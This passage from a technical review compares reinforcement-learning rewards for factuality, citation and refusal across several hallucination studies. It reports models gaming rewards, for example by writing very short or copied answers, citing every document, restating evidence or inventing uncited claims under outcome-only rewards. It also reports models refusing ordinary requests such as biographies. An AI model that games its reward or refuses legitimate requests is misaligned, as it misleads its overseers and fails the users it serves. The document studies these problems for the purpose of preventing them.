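| Continuous VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The percentages are the share of claims, or of short answers, that were wrong. The paper's headline reduction of 39.3% is relative and refers to the long-form average. On AlpacaEval, a language-model judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with another model's answers, adjusting for length. The paper reports that scores there fell by a relative 1.4% (0.8 points) with the binary reward and 22.8% (12.5 points) with the continuous one.

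On long answers, the binary reward outperforms the continuous one by only 3.1 points, and nearly all of that difference comes from Biography. The gaps on short answers and AlpacaEval are much wider.

On Biography, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. If the model had dropped claims at random, it would have kept only about four correct ones.

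This also suggests that the model added few claims that the passages don't mention. The test is stricter than the reward and counts a claim as wrong unless its evidence supports it, so filling biographies with uncheckable statements would have raised the measured hallucination rate.

### How the model learns to say "I don't know"

For a short question, the binary reward gives 1 to a correct answer, 1 to "I don't know" and 0 to a wrong answer. The more common reward gives 1 only to a correct answer, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

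GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, but Qwen3-8B already abstained occasionally, so GRPO could reinforce abstention. When the model usually gets a question wrong, an abstention scores above its group's average and becomes more probable. If the model always gets the question right, all eight answers score 1 and the reward doesn't change the policy. The KL penalty then favours the model's original behaviour of answering.

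The tests used PopQA, which has short questions about subjects of varying popularity, and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The shares of correct answers and initial abstentions below follow from the error rates and accuracies that Chen and colleagues report.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
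| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but these are percentage-point reductions. In relative terms, wrong answers fell by 62% on PopQA and 43% on GPQA.

The model was fairly good at abstaining on questions it would have answered incorrectly. On PopQA, abstaining lowered its share of correct answers by 2.4 points, whereas abstaining equally often at random would have lowered it by about 10. On GPQA, the drop was 4.6 points instead of about 13. When the researchers told it to guess every time, its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so training hadn't reduced its ability to answer.

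The reward is no higher for a correct answer than for an abstention, and the penalty for diverging from the anchor model is small. Suppose the anchor model says "I don't know" 1% of the time. With the penalty weight of 0.001 used for Qwen3-8B, a policy that always abstained would incur a penalty of only $0.001 \times \log 100 \approx 0.005$ and receive a reward of 1 on every question. In theory, training should therefore produce a model that abstains whenever it isn't almost certain. The trained model still answered 45% of PopQA questions and got 60% of those wrong, so training stopped far from that point.

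The model may also have abstained because the test prompts told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with such an instruction in half of its prompts. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Their reward for short questions differed from Binary RAR (1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining, 0 for a wrong answer), so the result may not carry over. They also found that the model became more cautious first in one run, with wrong answers falling sharply in the first 40 steps and correct answers increasing substantially only later.

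### The penalty, early stopping and general skills

A model can still hack the binary reward. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with a penalty weight of 0.001 wrote very short, uninformative answers, which reduced hallucination but lowered its AlpacaEval score. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. They trained the main 8-billion-parameter model at 0.001 and the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.003, so the failure presumably occurred in the smaller one, which would mean that the right penalty depends on the model as well as the reward.

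They also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. Runs with the binary reward typically lasted 2,000 steps, while the run with the continuous reward ended at 1,000, with its AlpacaEval score 22.8% below the starting point. An earlier checkpoint from that run would probably have lost less on AlpacaEval but also removed fewer hallucinations, so it would be fairer to compare the two rewards at equal hallucination rates.

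The continuous baseline also seems to have lacked the relevance term in Xilun Chen's reward, since its description mentions only the share of supported claims. Leaving out that term lowered the win rate of Xilun Chen's own model, so some of the loss on AlpacaEval may come from the missing term rather than from partial credit.

Scores for most other skills, including reasoning and coding, generally stayed close to their starting values under either reward. The continuous reward caused the clearest losses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another test that uses a language-model judge. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the binary reward lowered the score from 87.2 to 85.2, while the continuous one raised it to 88.7. On Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the binary reward and fell to 38.4 with the continuous one.

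Chen and colleagues tried three intermediate rewards to find out which features mattered:

- VeriScore turned into pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5, remained sensitive to style and reduced general performance.
- The share of claims that nothing contradicts led the model to write correct but less relevant statements.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier led it to imitate styles that the verifier preferred.

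So neither a pass mark nor a test for contradictions was enough by itself. However, with a pass mark of 0.5, an answer passes even if half its claims are unsupported. VeriScore with a pass mark of 1 would be a closer comparison, but the paper doesn't include it.

### Did the advantage hold?

Luo and colleagues also trained their five models with the binary reward. The table compares it with the continuous reward on a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the same five benchmarks.

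| Model | Score before | Continuous reward | Binary reward | Precision, binary minus continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | −1.1 |

The advantage did not hold, as the binary reward scored higher on three models and lower on two, and the combined scores never differed by more than 0.7 points. The only sizeable difference in precision came mostly from the difficult Factory questions, where the binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 62.0% to 67.6% but lowered its recall from 82.7% to 73.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of selective shortening.

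The two teams' results contrast most clearly on Biography, because both tested Qwen3-8B on it. The share of correct claims rose from 23.8% to 54.2% in Chen and colleagues' results but fell from 30.7% to 29.6% in Luo and colleagues' results.

Differences in training could explain this. Luo and colleagues don't state the penalty weight or the number of steps for these baselines, and Chen and colleagues showed that the penalty matters. Luo and colleagues also didn't rerun AlpacaEval, so their results don't show whether the binary reward does less harm to general skills.

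Some of the gap may come from the measurements. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five other ways of training models to be factual, including Xilun Chen's. They could not fully reproduce any of them, and none significantly outperformed the untrained model on a common benchmark. Their run of Xilun Chen's method used only a tenth of the original training, so it is a weak test of that method. Changing the source of evidence or the judge moved the scores more than any training method did. Chen and colleagues checked biographies against passages about the person, while Luo and colleagues searched for each claim.

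### Stricter versions

Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested a stricter binary reward for long answers. This reward requires evidence for every claim, so an answer also fails if it makes a claim the evidence doesn't mention. They used no KL penalty but deducted up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little information. They also used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers all get the same reward.

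Multiplying their average claim counts by their accuracy figures gives the following results for Qwen3-4B.

| Test set | Supported claims, before | Supported claims, after | Other claims, before | Other claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Factual questions (LongFact) | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding) | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

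On biographies, where most of the original claims were unsupported, the model removed about ten unsupported claims per answer and lost no supported ones on average. On the other two sets, where most claims were already supported, it lost about three supported claims for each unsupported one it removed. So although Chen and colleagues found that the number of correct claims stayed nearly constant on Biography, this may not hold for questions that the model already answers well.

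Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't noticeably increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. This marginally improved the accuracy of individual claims but made little difference to the share of fully correct answers.

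A strict reward can also harm tasks that have little to do with facts. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 only if an answer had no unsupported or contradicted sentence. The share of answers that met this standard rose from 21.4% to 41.2%. But average coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 45.9% to 33.4%, and the model's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

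Small bonuses for detail and relevance, modelled on Xilun Chen's, brought the creative-writing win rate back to 20.6%, but only 30.8% of answers were then fully supported. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, the strict reward cut the win rate from 4.6% to 1.6%, and the same bonuses raised it only to 2.4%.

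## Answers rewarded for correctness, citations and refusal

Many question-answering systems give the model retrieved documents along with the question. If the developer also has a gold answer, a reward can compare the output with both the documents and the gold answer. PARENT did this for tables, giving a word credit if it matched the reference or the table. A reward for answers can be stricter, requiring that the output match the gold answer and that the documents support it. The reward also has to encourage the model to decline when the documents don't contain the answer.

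### The rewards in Ground-GRPO

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to answer in short statements, each followed by the numbers of the documents that support it. If the documents don't answer the question, the correct output is a standard apology. Their method, Ground-GRPO, adds up four rewards:

- **Answer:** a statement earns 0.5 if it contains a gold answer, word for word.
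- **Citation:** a statement that contains a gold answer earns another 0.5 if its citation is correct and loses 0.5 if it isn't. An entailment model checks whether the cited documents support the statement.
- **Refusal:** if the documents contain the answer, the model earns 0.5 for not refusing. If they don't, a refusal earns its similarity to the standard apology, from 0.85 to 1, and anything else earns 0.
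- **Format:** the model earns up to 2 points for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. Without the right format, it gets none of the other rewards.

A correct statement earns 1 only if its citation is good. With a bad citation it earns 0, the same as a wrong statement. A true answer from memory also earns 0 if the documents don't contain it.

### Scoring one answer by hand

The usual measures of citation quality are recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of statements supported by their cited documents taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

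Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, who designed it and how long it is. Document D1 gives the year, D2 the designer and D3 the length. The model answers: "The bridge opened in 1932 (D1). Ines Falk designed it. It is 503 metres long (D1, D3)." All three facts are correct, but the second sentence lacks a citation and the third cites D1 unnecessarily.

Two of the three statements have adequate support, so recall is 2/3. Two of the three citations are useful, so precision is also 2/3, and F1 is 0.67.

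The training reward is harder to work out, because Sim and colleagues define it for single statements and don't say whether an unnecessary citation counts as incorrect. They say they want minimal citations, but the check they describe only tests whether the cited documents support the answer. The table below shows the reward under both readings. It adds up the statement scores, treats a missing citation as incorrect, and leaves out the format and refusal rewards.

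| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | F1 | Reward, superfluous citations allowed | Reward, superfluous citations incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct citations throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One missing, one superfluous | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| All three documents after every statement | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| No citations | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

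If the check only tests for support, a model can get full marks by citing every document. The trained models don't seem to have done this on a large scale, since citation F1, the test metric, penalises superfluous citations and rose by an average of 16.4 points for instruction-tuned models and 11.3 for reasoning models.

Adding up the statements' scores also lets a model exploit the reward in another way. Wrong statements carry no penalty, so a model could list every name in the documents and collect credit for the right ones. Averaging the scores would prevent this, but then one safe statement would score as well as a complete list of correct ones.

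### Other ways to reward citations

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions and write long reports, uses recall and precision directly as a reward. A language-model judge rates the support for each claim as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and decides whether an uncited claim needed a citation. It then rates the cited text as relevant or irrelevant. But the judge sees all the passages cited for a claim as one text, so one relevant passage may hide several superfluous ones.

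Other rewards compare the citation with a gold citation instead of checking what it supports. In *MCite-RL* (2026), the model marks the region of an image that supports its answer. The reward is the area where the marked and gold regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Marking too large a region therefore lowers the reward. If the gold region fills a tenth of the image, marking the whole image earns only 0.1.

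A gold citation can also be too narrow. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model to find the paper that an author cited for a passage, and counts only that paper as correct. It describes this as a proxy for finding the right source, since another paper may support the passage equally well. Such a reward can therefore mark a valid source as wrong, just as a reward based on a single reference summary can penalize a good summary that differs from it.

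### When does refusing pay?

Ground-GRPO's rewards determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Let $p$ be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that the documents contain the answer, and $c$ the answer and citation reward it can expect if they do. Answering then earns $p(0.5+c)$ on average and refusing earns about $1-p$, so refusing is better when

$$p < \frac{1}{1.5+c}.$$

If the expected answer is one correct, well-cited statement ($c=1$), refusal is the better choice when $p$ is below 0.4. If the expected answer is correct but badly cited ($c=0$), refusal is better when $p$ is below about 0.67. The penalty for bad citations also encourages refusal, because without it $c$ in the second case would be 0.5 and the threshold would fall to 0.5.

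On training data where half the questions are answerable, refusing everything would earn an average reward of about 0.5, while answering everything would earn $(0.5+c)/2$, which is higher when $c$ exceeds 0.5. The rewards for attempting an answer and getting it right are therefore meant to prevent blanket refusal, but they can do so only if the model already answers reasonably well.

The refusal check is crude because it compares strings. A refusal worded differently from the expected one earns nothing on an unanswerable question, but it earns 0.5 on an answerable one because the check counts it as an attempt to answer.

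### Two stages and their results

Sim and colleagues trained in two stages. The first left out the refusal reward and used 300 answerable questions, 100 each from ASQA, QAMPARI (whose answers are lists) and ELI5 (whose questions call for explanations). The second added the refusal reward and used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable.

They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in an instruction-tuned version and a version that reasons before answering. Their main measure, Trust-Score, averages the F1 scores for correct answers, refusals and citations. The score for correct answers counts only gold claims that the documents support, much as PARENT gives less weight to parts of a reference that the table doesn't support.

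Training raised Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points for the reasoning models and 7.0 for the instruction-tuned ones. The reasoning models improved on all three parts of the score, by 8.0 points for correct answers, 15.2 for refusals and 11.3 for citations. After training, they answered between half and four fifths of the questions.

The averages hide a failure among the instruction-tuned models. Their results after training were:

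| Instruction-tuned model | ASQA: answered | ASQA: Trust-Score | QAMPARI: answered | QAMPARI: Trust-Score | ELI5: answered | ELI5: Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.6% | 55.5 | 99.8% | 14.9 | 98.2% | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8% | 68.8 | 52.5% | 44.0 | 34.2% | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 54.5 | 100% | 14.6 | 100% | 24.4 |
| Questions with an answer in the documents | 64% | – | 30% | – | 21% | – |

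After training, two of the three models hardly ever refused, even though the second stage rewarded refusal. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had answered only 1% to 4% of questions before training but refused none afterward.

The first stage may be responsible. It included only answerable questions, so every refusal scored poorly, and GRPO can't reinforce refusals in the second stage if the model no longer samples any. Training the model to imitate example answers first seems to help. When Sim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from GPT-4, which included refusals, and then applied Ground-GRPO, the model answered 57% of ASQA questions and 41% of QAMPARI questions.

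But the first stage helped the reasoning models, at least when the second followed it. The table shows how many questions they answered on ExpertQA, a dataset that Sim and colleagues didn't train on. About 31% of ExpertQA's questions are answerable, as calculated from the scores of a model that answered every question.

| Reasoning model | Answered, before | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages | Trust-Score, before | Trust-Score, both stages |
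|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.5% | 94.3% | 85.1% | 68.5% | 40.7 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 99.4% | 80.8% | 52.7% | 42.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% | 45.5% | 27.7 | 47.1 |

The second stage alone barely changed how often the models refused, but after a first stage of only 300 questions, it made them refuse far more often. Sim and colleagues argue that the combined reward is too noisy for a model that hasn't yet learned to answer and cite. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same order of training failed for two of the instruction-tuned models.

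### Did the safeguards work?

Sim and colleagues tested one safeguard directly by removing the penalty for bad citations. Both instruction-tuned Qwen models then answered nearly every question. This says little about Qwen3-4B, which did so even with the penalty, but Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 67.96 to 22.78. (The text calls this a citation score, but 67.96 is the refusal score in the results table.)

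The lower figure is exactly what a model gets if it never refuses. QAMPARI has 295 answerable questions out of 1,000, so answering all of them gives the decision to answer a precision of 0.295, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.456. The F1 for refusing is 0, so the average of the two is 0.228, or 22.8%. The experiment therefore shows that the citation penalty can prevent a model from answering every question, as the threshold calculation suggests, but not whether it prevents superfluous citations.

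The Ground-GRPO experiments didn't include a run without the reward for attempting an answer, so they didn't isolate its effect as a safeguard against blanket refusal. After Ground-GRPO alone, all three instruction-tuned models refused too rarely, answering more questions than the documents could support.

Models that had first learned from GPT-4's answers did show a milder form of caution. Applying Ground-GRPO to them raised Trust-Score by an average of 4.4 points on ELI5 but lowered it by 9.7 on QAMPARI. Sim and colleagues suspect that the strict reward taught the models to give only one or two answers they were confident about, although the documents contained more. Exact matching may also have marked some correct answers wrong because of small differences in wording.

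A reward for refusing can also affect tasks it wasn't meant for. In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues rewarded refusal only on short questions, but they found in a human evaluation that Qwen3-4B then refused about 30% of requests for biographies. Refusing is better than inventing a life story, but a reader might have preferred a short biography with the few facts the model knew.

### CANOE: training on short answers to improve long ones

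Exact matching works for short answers, but a summary or an explanation has no single correct wording. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (AAAI 2026), Si, Zhao and colleagues tried to improve long answers with CANOE, a method whose rewards need only a short gold answer.

They built the training data from Wikidata, a public database of facts such as "Super Mario – country of origin – Japan". GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question for each fact, and the last item of the fact served as the gold answer. The 10,000 examples were of four kinds:

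- The passage states the answer directly.
- The model has to connect two to four facts.
- The passage mixes texts about up to three different questions.
- The passage contradicts common knowledge, for example by giving Super Mario a different country of origin.

The last kind discourages answering from memory, because the remembered answer is wrong according to the passage.

In early experiments, Si and colleagues trained models with GRPO and rewarded them only for giving the correct short answer. The models learned to copy a few words from the passage, and then did the same on tasks that required full sentences. For example, one model summarised an article about a struggling comedy club as just "Comedy clubs."

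CANOE asks the model for its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences, and a short answer of a few words. The short answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the gold answer, and the correct format earns another 1. Si and colleagues score the long answer with what they call a proxy reward. They give a language model the long answer in place of the original passage and ask the question again. The long answer earns 1 if the language model produces the gold answer.

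If the passage claims that Super Mario comes from Norway, the long answer "Super Mario originated from Norway" passes and "Super Mario originated from Japan" fails. This makes it possible to score free text with an exact match.

However, the proxy reward checks only whether the long answer contains the fact that answers the question. "Super Mario originated from Norway, where a fisherman invented him in 1950" would pass even if the passage never mentions a fisherman. A copy of the whole passage would pass too. The proxy reward therefore measures recall of a single fact and ignores precision.

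### Results on eleven tasks

Even so, long answers became more faithful according to a checker that wasn't part of the reward. For Llama-3-8B, the table shows the share of short-task outputs that contained the gold answer, and the share of outputs on the three long tasks in which MiniCheck found every statement supported.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B with CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
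| ConFiQA (passages contradict known facts) | 58.2% | 80.9% | 42.7% |
| CNQ (passages contradict known facts) | 45.2% | 73.4% | 55.9% |
| FaithEval (passages contradict known facts) | 52.0% | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| FiQA (passages agree with known facts) | 59.3% | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Four sets of questions with retrieved passages | 44.8% | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| XSum (summaries) | 64.2% | 74.4% | 80.7% |
| WikiLarge (simplified text) | 77.1% | 84.4% | 88.1% |
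| CLAPNQ (long answers) | 58.5% | 64.9% | 70.3% |
| Average | 57.4% | 73.6% | 65.3% |

CANOE's small models outperform GPT-4o on average, which the paper emphasises, but GPT-4o did better on the retrieved passages and on all three long tasks. CANOE's lead came from the other four sets, three of which use contradictory passages like the ones in its training data. The largest gains in the paper also come partly from a change in format. On FiQA, exact matches rose by 71.3 points, while the share of outputs that contained the right answer rose by 25.6 points. Before training, the model often put the right answer inside a longer sentence, and training taught it to give only the answer.

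The improvement of 6 to 10 points on the long tasks is smaller but more relevant to the method's aim, because the training data had no gold long answers.

Si and colleagues tested their safeguard against copying short phrases. With plain GRPO on the same data, average accuracy on short tasks rose from 51.9% to 66.6%, but GPT-4o's rating of the long outputs fell from 64.3 to 23.5. With the full method, accuracy was 73.1% and the rating was 79.7. The researchers didn't report a MiniCheck score for plain GRPO because a checker can find nothing unsupported in fragments such as "Comedy clubs", which made the score meaningless.

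The test removed the separate long answer and the proxy reward together, so it doesn't show which one solved the problem. Asking for a long answer in full sentences might have been enough to preserve the model's ability to write one. The main results also don't measure how much of its long answers the model copied, and MiniCheck tends to favour copied sentences.

Si and colleagues tested the contradictory passages, which are meant to keep the model from answering from memory, by replacing them with factual ones. Accuracy on the short tasks fell from 73.1% to 67.8%, and the MiniCheck score on the long tasks fell from 74.6% to 69.7%. CANOE does not reward refusal, since every training passage contains an answer.

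### EvidenceRL: correct diagnoses with supported reasons

A model can also give the right answer for reasons that the evidence doesn't support. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded both the answer and the explanation. In medicine, a model read an intensive care patient's records and gave five possible heart diagnoses, each with an explanation. In law, it answered multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam and explained each choice.

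The reward gives 1 point for the correct format, up to 1 for correctness and up to 2 for grounding, meaning that the evidence supports the explanation. To measure grounding, an entailment model estimates the probability that the evidence entails the explanation, minus the probability that the evidence contradicts it. For medicine, the model scores the explanation against each section of the patient's record, and the reward uses the score furthest from zero. For law, the model compares each sentence with a legal passage that supports the correct answer.

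Tamo and colleagues used a language-model judge only for evaluation, although the paper's introduction describes it as the source of the correctness reward. During training, a diagnosis counted as correct if a program that compares medical terms found it similar enough to a recorded diagnosis. For legal questions, the program compared answer letters. The medical check was strict, and when it accepted a diagnosis, the judge also marked it correct 97.2% of the time for untrained models and 98.0% for trained ones.

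A model can easily score well by restating the evidence, because the record entails any explanation that repeats one of its test results, whatever diagnosis the explanation accompanies. A wrong answer with a fully supported explanation earns 3 points out of 4, the same as a right answer whose explanation the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The correctness reward is meant to make the model do more than restate the evidence.

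Tamo and colleagues measured success mainly by "faithfulness", which they define as the share of correct answers whose explanations the evidence supports. In medicine, faithfulness rose from 72.5% to 87.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and the F1 score for its diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. In law, faithfulness rose from 32.8% to 67.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

These faithfulness figures come from the same entailment models used to compute the rewards. For medicine, Tamo and colleagues repeated the measurement with an independent entailment model. The table gives the range of changes across the five models they trained.

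| Change after training, in percentage points | Entailment model used as the reward | Independent entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, supported explanation | +5.3 to +29.8 | +1.0 to +16.0 |
| Wrong diagnosis, contradicted explanation | −1.5 to −13.4 | −0.3 to −1.8 |
| Faithfulness | +5.9 to +19.5 | +1.0 to +15.5 |

All the changes are improvements under both models, so the gains aren't only an artefact of the reward. But they are smaller under the independent model, especially in the second row, which Tamo and colleagues call hallucinations and use to claim a nearly fivefold reduction. They attribute the difference to the independent model's lack of medical training, but the policies may also have adapted to the first model's errors. Ratings by doctors would help distinguish between these explanations.

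There was no independent measurement for law. The published percentages correspond to 117 questions, although the paper gives the size of the test set as 173.

| Llama-3.1-8B on the bar exam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, supported explanation | 22 | 48 |
| Correct answer, other explanation | 45 | 23 |
| Wrong answer, supported explanation | 8 | 26 |
| Wrong answer, other explanation | 42 | 20 |

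The number of correct answers rose only from 67 to 71, but supported explanations became much more common for both right and wrong answers. Before training, 8 of the 50 wrong answers had a supported explanation, compared with 26 of the 46 afterwards. The model may have learned to repeat the legal passage, or it may have learned to reason from the passage and still reached the wrong conclusion. Counting the copied words in the explanations would help distinguish between these possibilities.

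The paper's tests don't settle whether the correctness reward prevents restating, because Tamo and colleagues didn't run GRPO with the grounding reward alone. They did remove the grounding reward, which lowered grounding in medicine and slightly raised accuracy. The closest comparison is a model they trained with DPO on pairs of answers chosen only for grounding. For Llama-3.2-3B, this DPO training raised faithfulness to 82.2% but left the diagnostic F1 score almost unchanged, at 38.7. For two of the Gemma models, it gave higher faithfulness than EvidenceRL with nearly the same accuracy, although the preferred answers in those pairs often came from other models.

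## Reasoning rewarded for staying with the evidence

The EvidenceRL models explained their answers using a patient record or legal passage, whereas search agents have to find their own evidence. A search agent reasons, sends a query to a search tool, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it answers. Developers usually train such agents with an outcome-only reward, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whether the answer came from the retrieved documents or the model's memory.

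### Better answers with worse support

In *MedAgent-R1*, Jiangwang Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured how this reward affects an agent that answers medical questions. The agent is built on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and can run up to eight searches per question across clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. It then writes an evidence summary, in which every claim should cite a numbered search result, and gives its answer.

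The researchers first trained the model to imitate 38,000 examples from stronger models, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported summaries. They then trained it with GRPO on other questions, rewarding only the outcome in one run and adding a reward for faithfulness in another.

| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims | Overlap with doctors' claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
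| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Faithfulness reward added | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its cited results supports it, so a fabricated claim can still be true. The last column compares each summary with the claims that doctors thought it should contain. Under the outcome-only reward, accuracy rose by five points while the share of fabricated claims nearly doubled. A 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with fabrication rising from 15.2% to 30.5%.

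One test question concerned a man with diabetes and an earlier heart attack. The outcome-only model found one guideline and recommended the right drugs. It then wrote, without a citation, that one type of drug had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The reduction was actually 14%, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. The output still earned the full outcome-only reward.

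When an answer is correct, GRPO with an outcome-only reward also reinforces any unsupported claims that come with it, even though the reward doesn't favour fabrication directly. If answering from memory often gives correct answers, training reinforces that habit, and only a weak KL penalty (weight 0.001) keeps the model close to the careful summaries it learned by imitation.

### How an average hides the loss

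Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the outputs from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and they call the average of the five ratings the Holistic Reliability Score. A high "overclaiming" rating means the output avoids overclaiming.

| Quality | Imitation only | Outcome-only | Change | Faithfulness reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | +0.60 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | +0.30 | 4.18 |
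| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | −0.43 | 4.55 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | +0.78 | 4.42 |
| Overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | −0.10 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | +0.23 | 4.38 |

Outcome-only training raised three ratings by a total of 1.68 points and lowered the other two by a total of 0.53. This net gain of 1.15 points raised the composite, the average of the five ratings, by 0.23. Factual support could have fallen by another 1.15 points, to 1.67, before the composite dropped back to its starting value. A rating of 1 means that the evidence supports very few of the claims.

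A developer who looked only at the composite would have concluded that the model had become more reliable. The lowest of the five ratings, which fell from 3.10 to 2.82, would have been a better warning. An average used as a reward has the same problem, because the policy can offset weaker support with gains elsewhere.

### Credit for the answer only when the evidence holds up

The faithfulness reward in MedAgent-R1 limits that trade with a gate. In simplified notation,

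$$R = A\,G + 0.5\,F + 0.2\,V - 0.1\,C.$$

$A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $V$ is the share of searches that returned something relevant, and $C$ is the number of searches divided by eight. To compute $F$, an entailment classifier compares each claim with the results it cites, and the highest probability becomes the claim's score. If every claim scores above 0.7, $F$ is the average score and the gate $G$ is 1. Otherwise, $F$ is −0.5 and $G$ is 0, so a correct answer earns no credit.

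Suppose the agent makes three relevant searches, and its claims average 0.9 when they all pass.

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every claim supported | 1.61 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 0.61 |
| Correct answer, one claim unsupported | −0.09 |
| Wrong answer, one claim unsupported | −0.09 |

The reward penalizes one unsupported claim more than a wrong answer. This rule could encourage very short summaries, as the all-or-nothing reward for long answers did, but an F1 of 82.6 is possible only if the summaries included at least 70% of the doctors' claims on average. The model didn't copy wholesale either, since word overlap with the supporting results rose only from 0.31 after imitation to 0.34.

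Removing the gate but keeping the $0.5F$ term raised fabrication from 4.7% to 12.8%, and removing both raised it to 28.5%. Accuracy changed by less than half a point in both cases, so better grounding barely affected it on these questions. Doubling the weight on $F$ raised the overlap with the doctors' claims to 86.2, but accuracy fell by about a point and the model began to hedge.

GPT-5.5 judged the results, rather than the classifier that issued the reward, and two doctors also checked 300 cited claims. The doctors rejected 29.9% of the claims from the outcome-only model and 5.2% of those from the model with the full reward. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so the gap between these rates is more informative than either rate alone. All these checks test whether a cited result supports a claim, so they can miss misleading emphasis or an omitted caveat.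 The reward also scores only the evidence summary, not the thinking before it.

### Rewarding the links between searches, thoughts and answers

The thinking is the target of VERITAS, a training method that Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built on a search agent called Search-R1. They define three links in an agent's work:

- **Thought to search:** the query should follow from a gap in knowledge that the preceding thought raised.
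- **Information to thought:** the next thought should draw on the search results, without ignoring or contradicting them.
- **Thought to answer:** the last thought should support the final answer.

They first examined existing agents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, a language-model judge accepted 81.7% of Search-R1's links from thought to search but only 56.4% of those from information to thought. Because the agents were measured only after training, it is unclear whether outcome-only training weakened the second link or just failed to strengthen it.

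A variant of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting was about as accurate as the original but much less faithful. Averaged over seven question sets, its accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 43.1% for the original. Its faithfulness was 36.3% from information to thought, compared with 60.8%, and 15.0% from thought to answer, compared with 80.8%. Zhou and colleagues read the variant's outputs and found that it often went straight from one set of results to the next query. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

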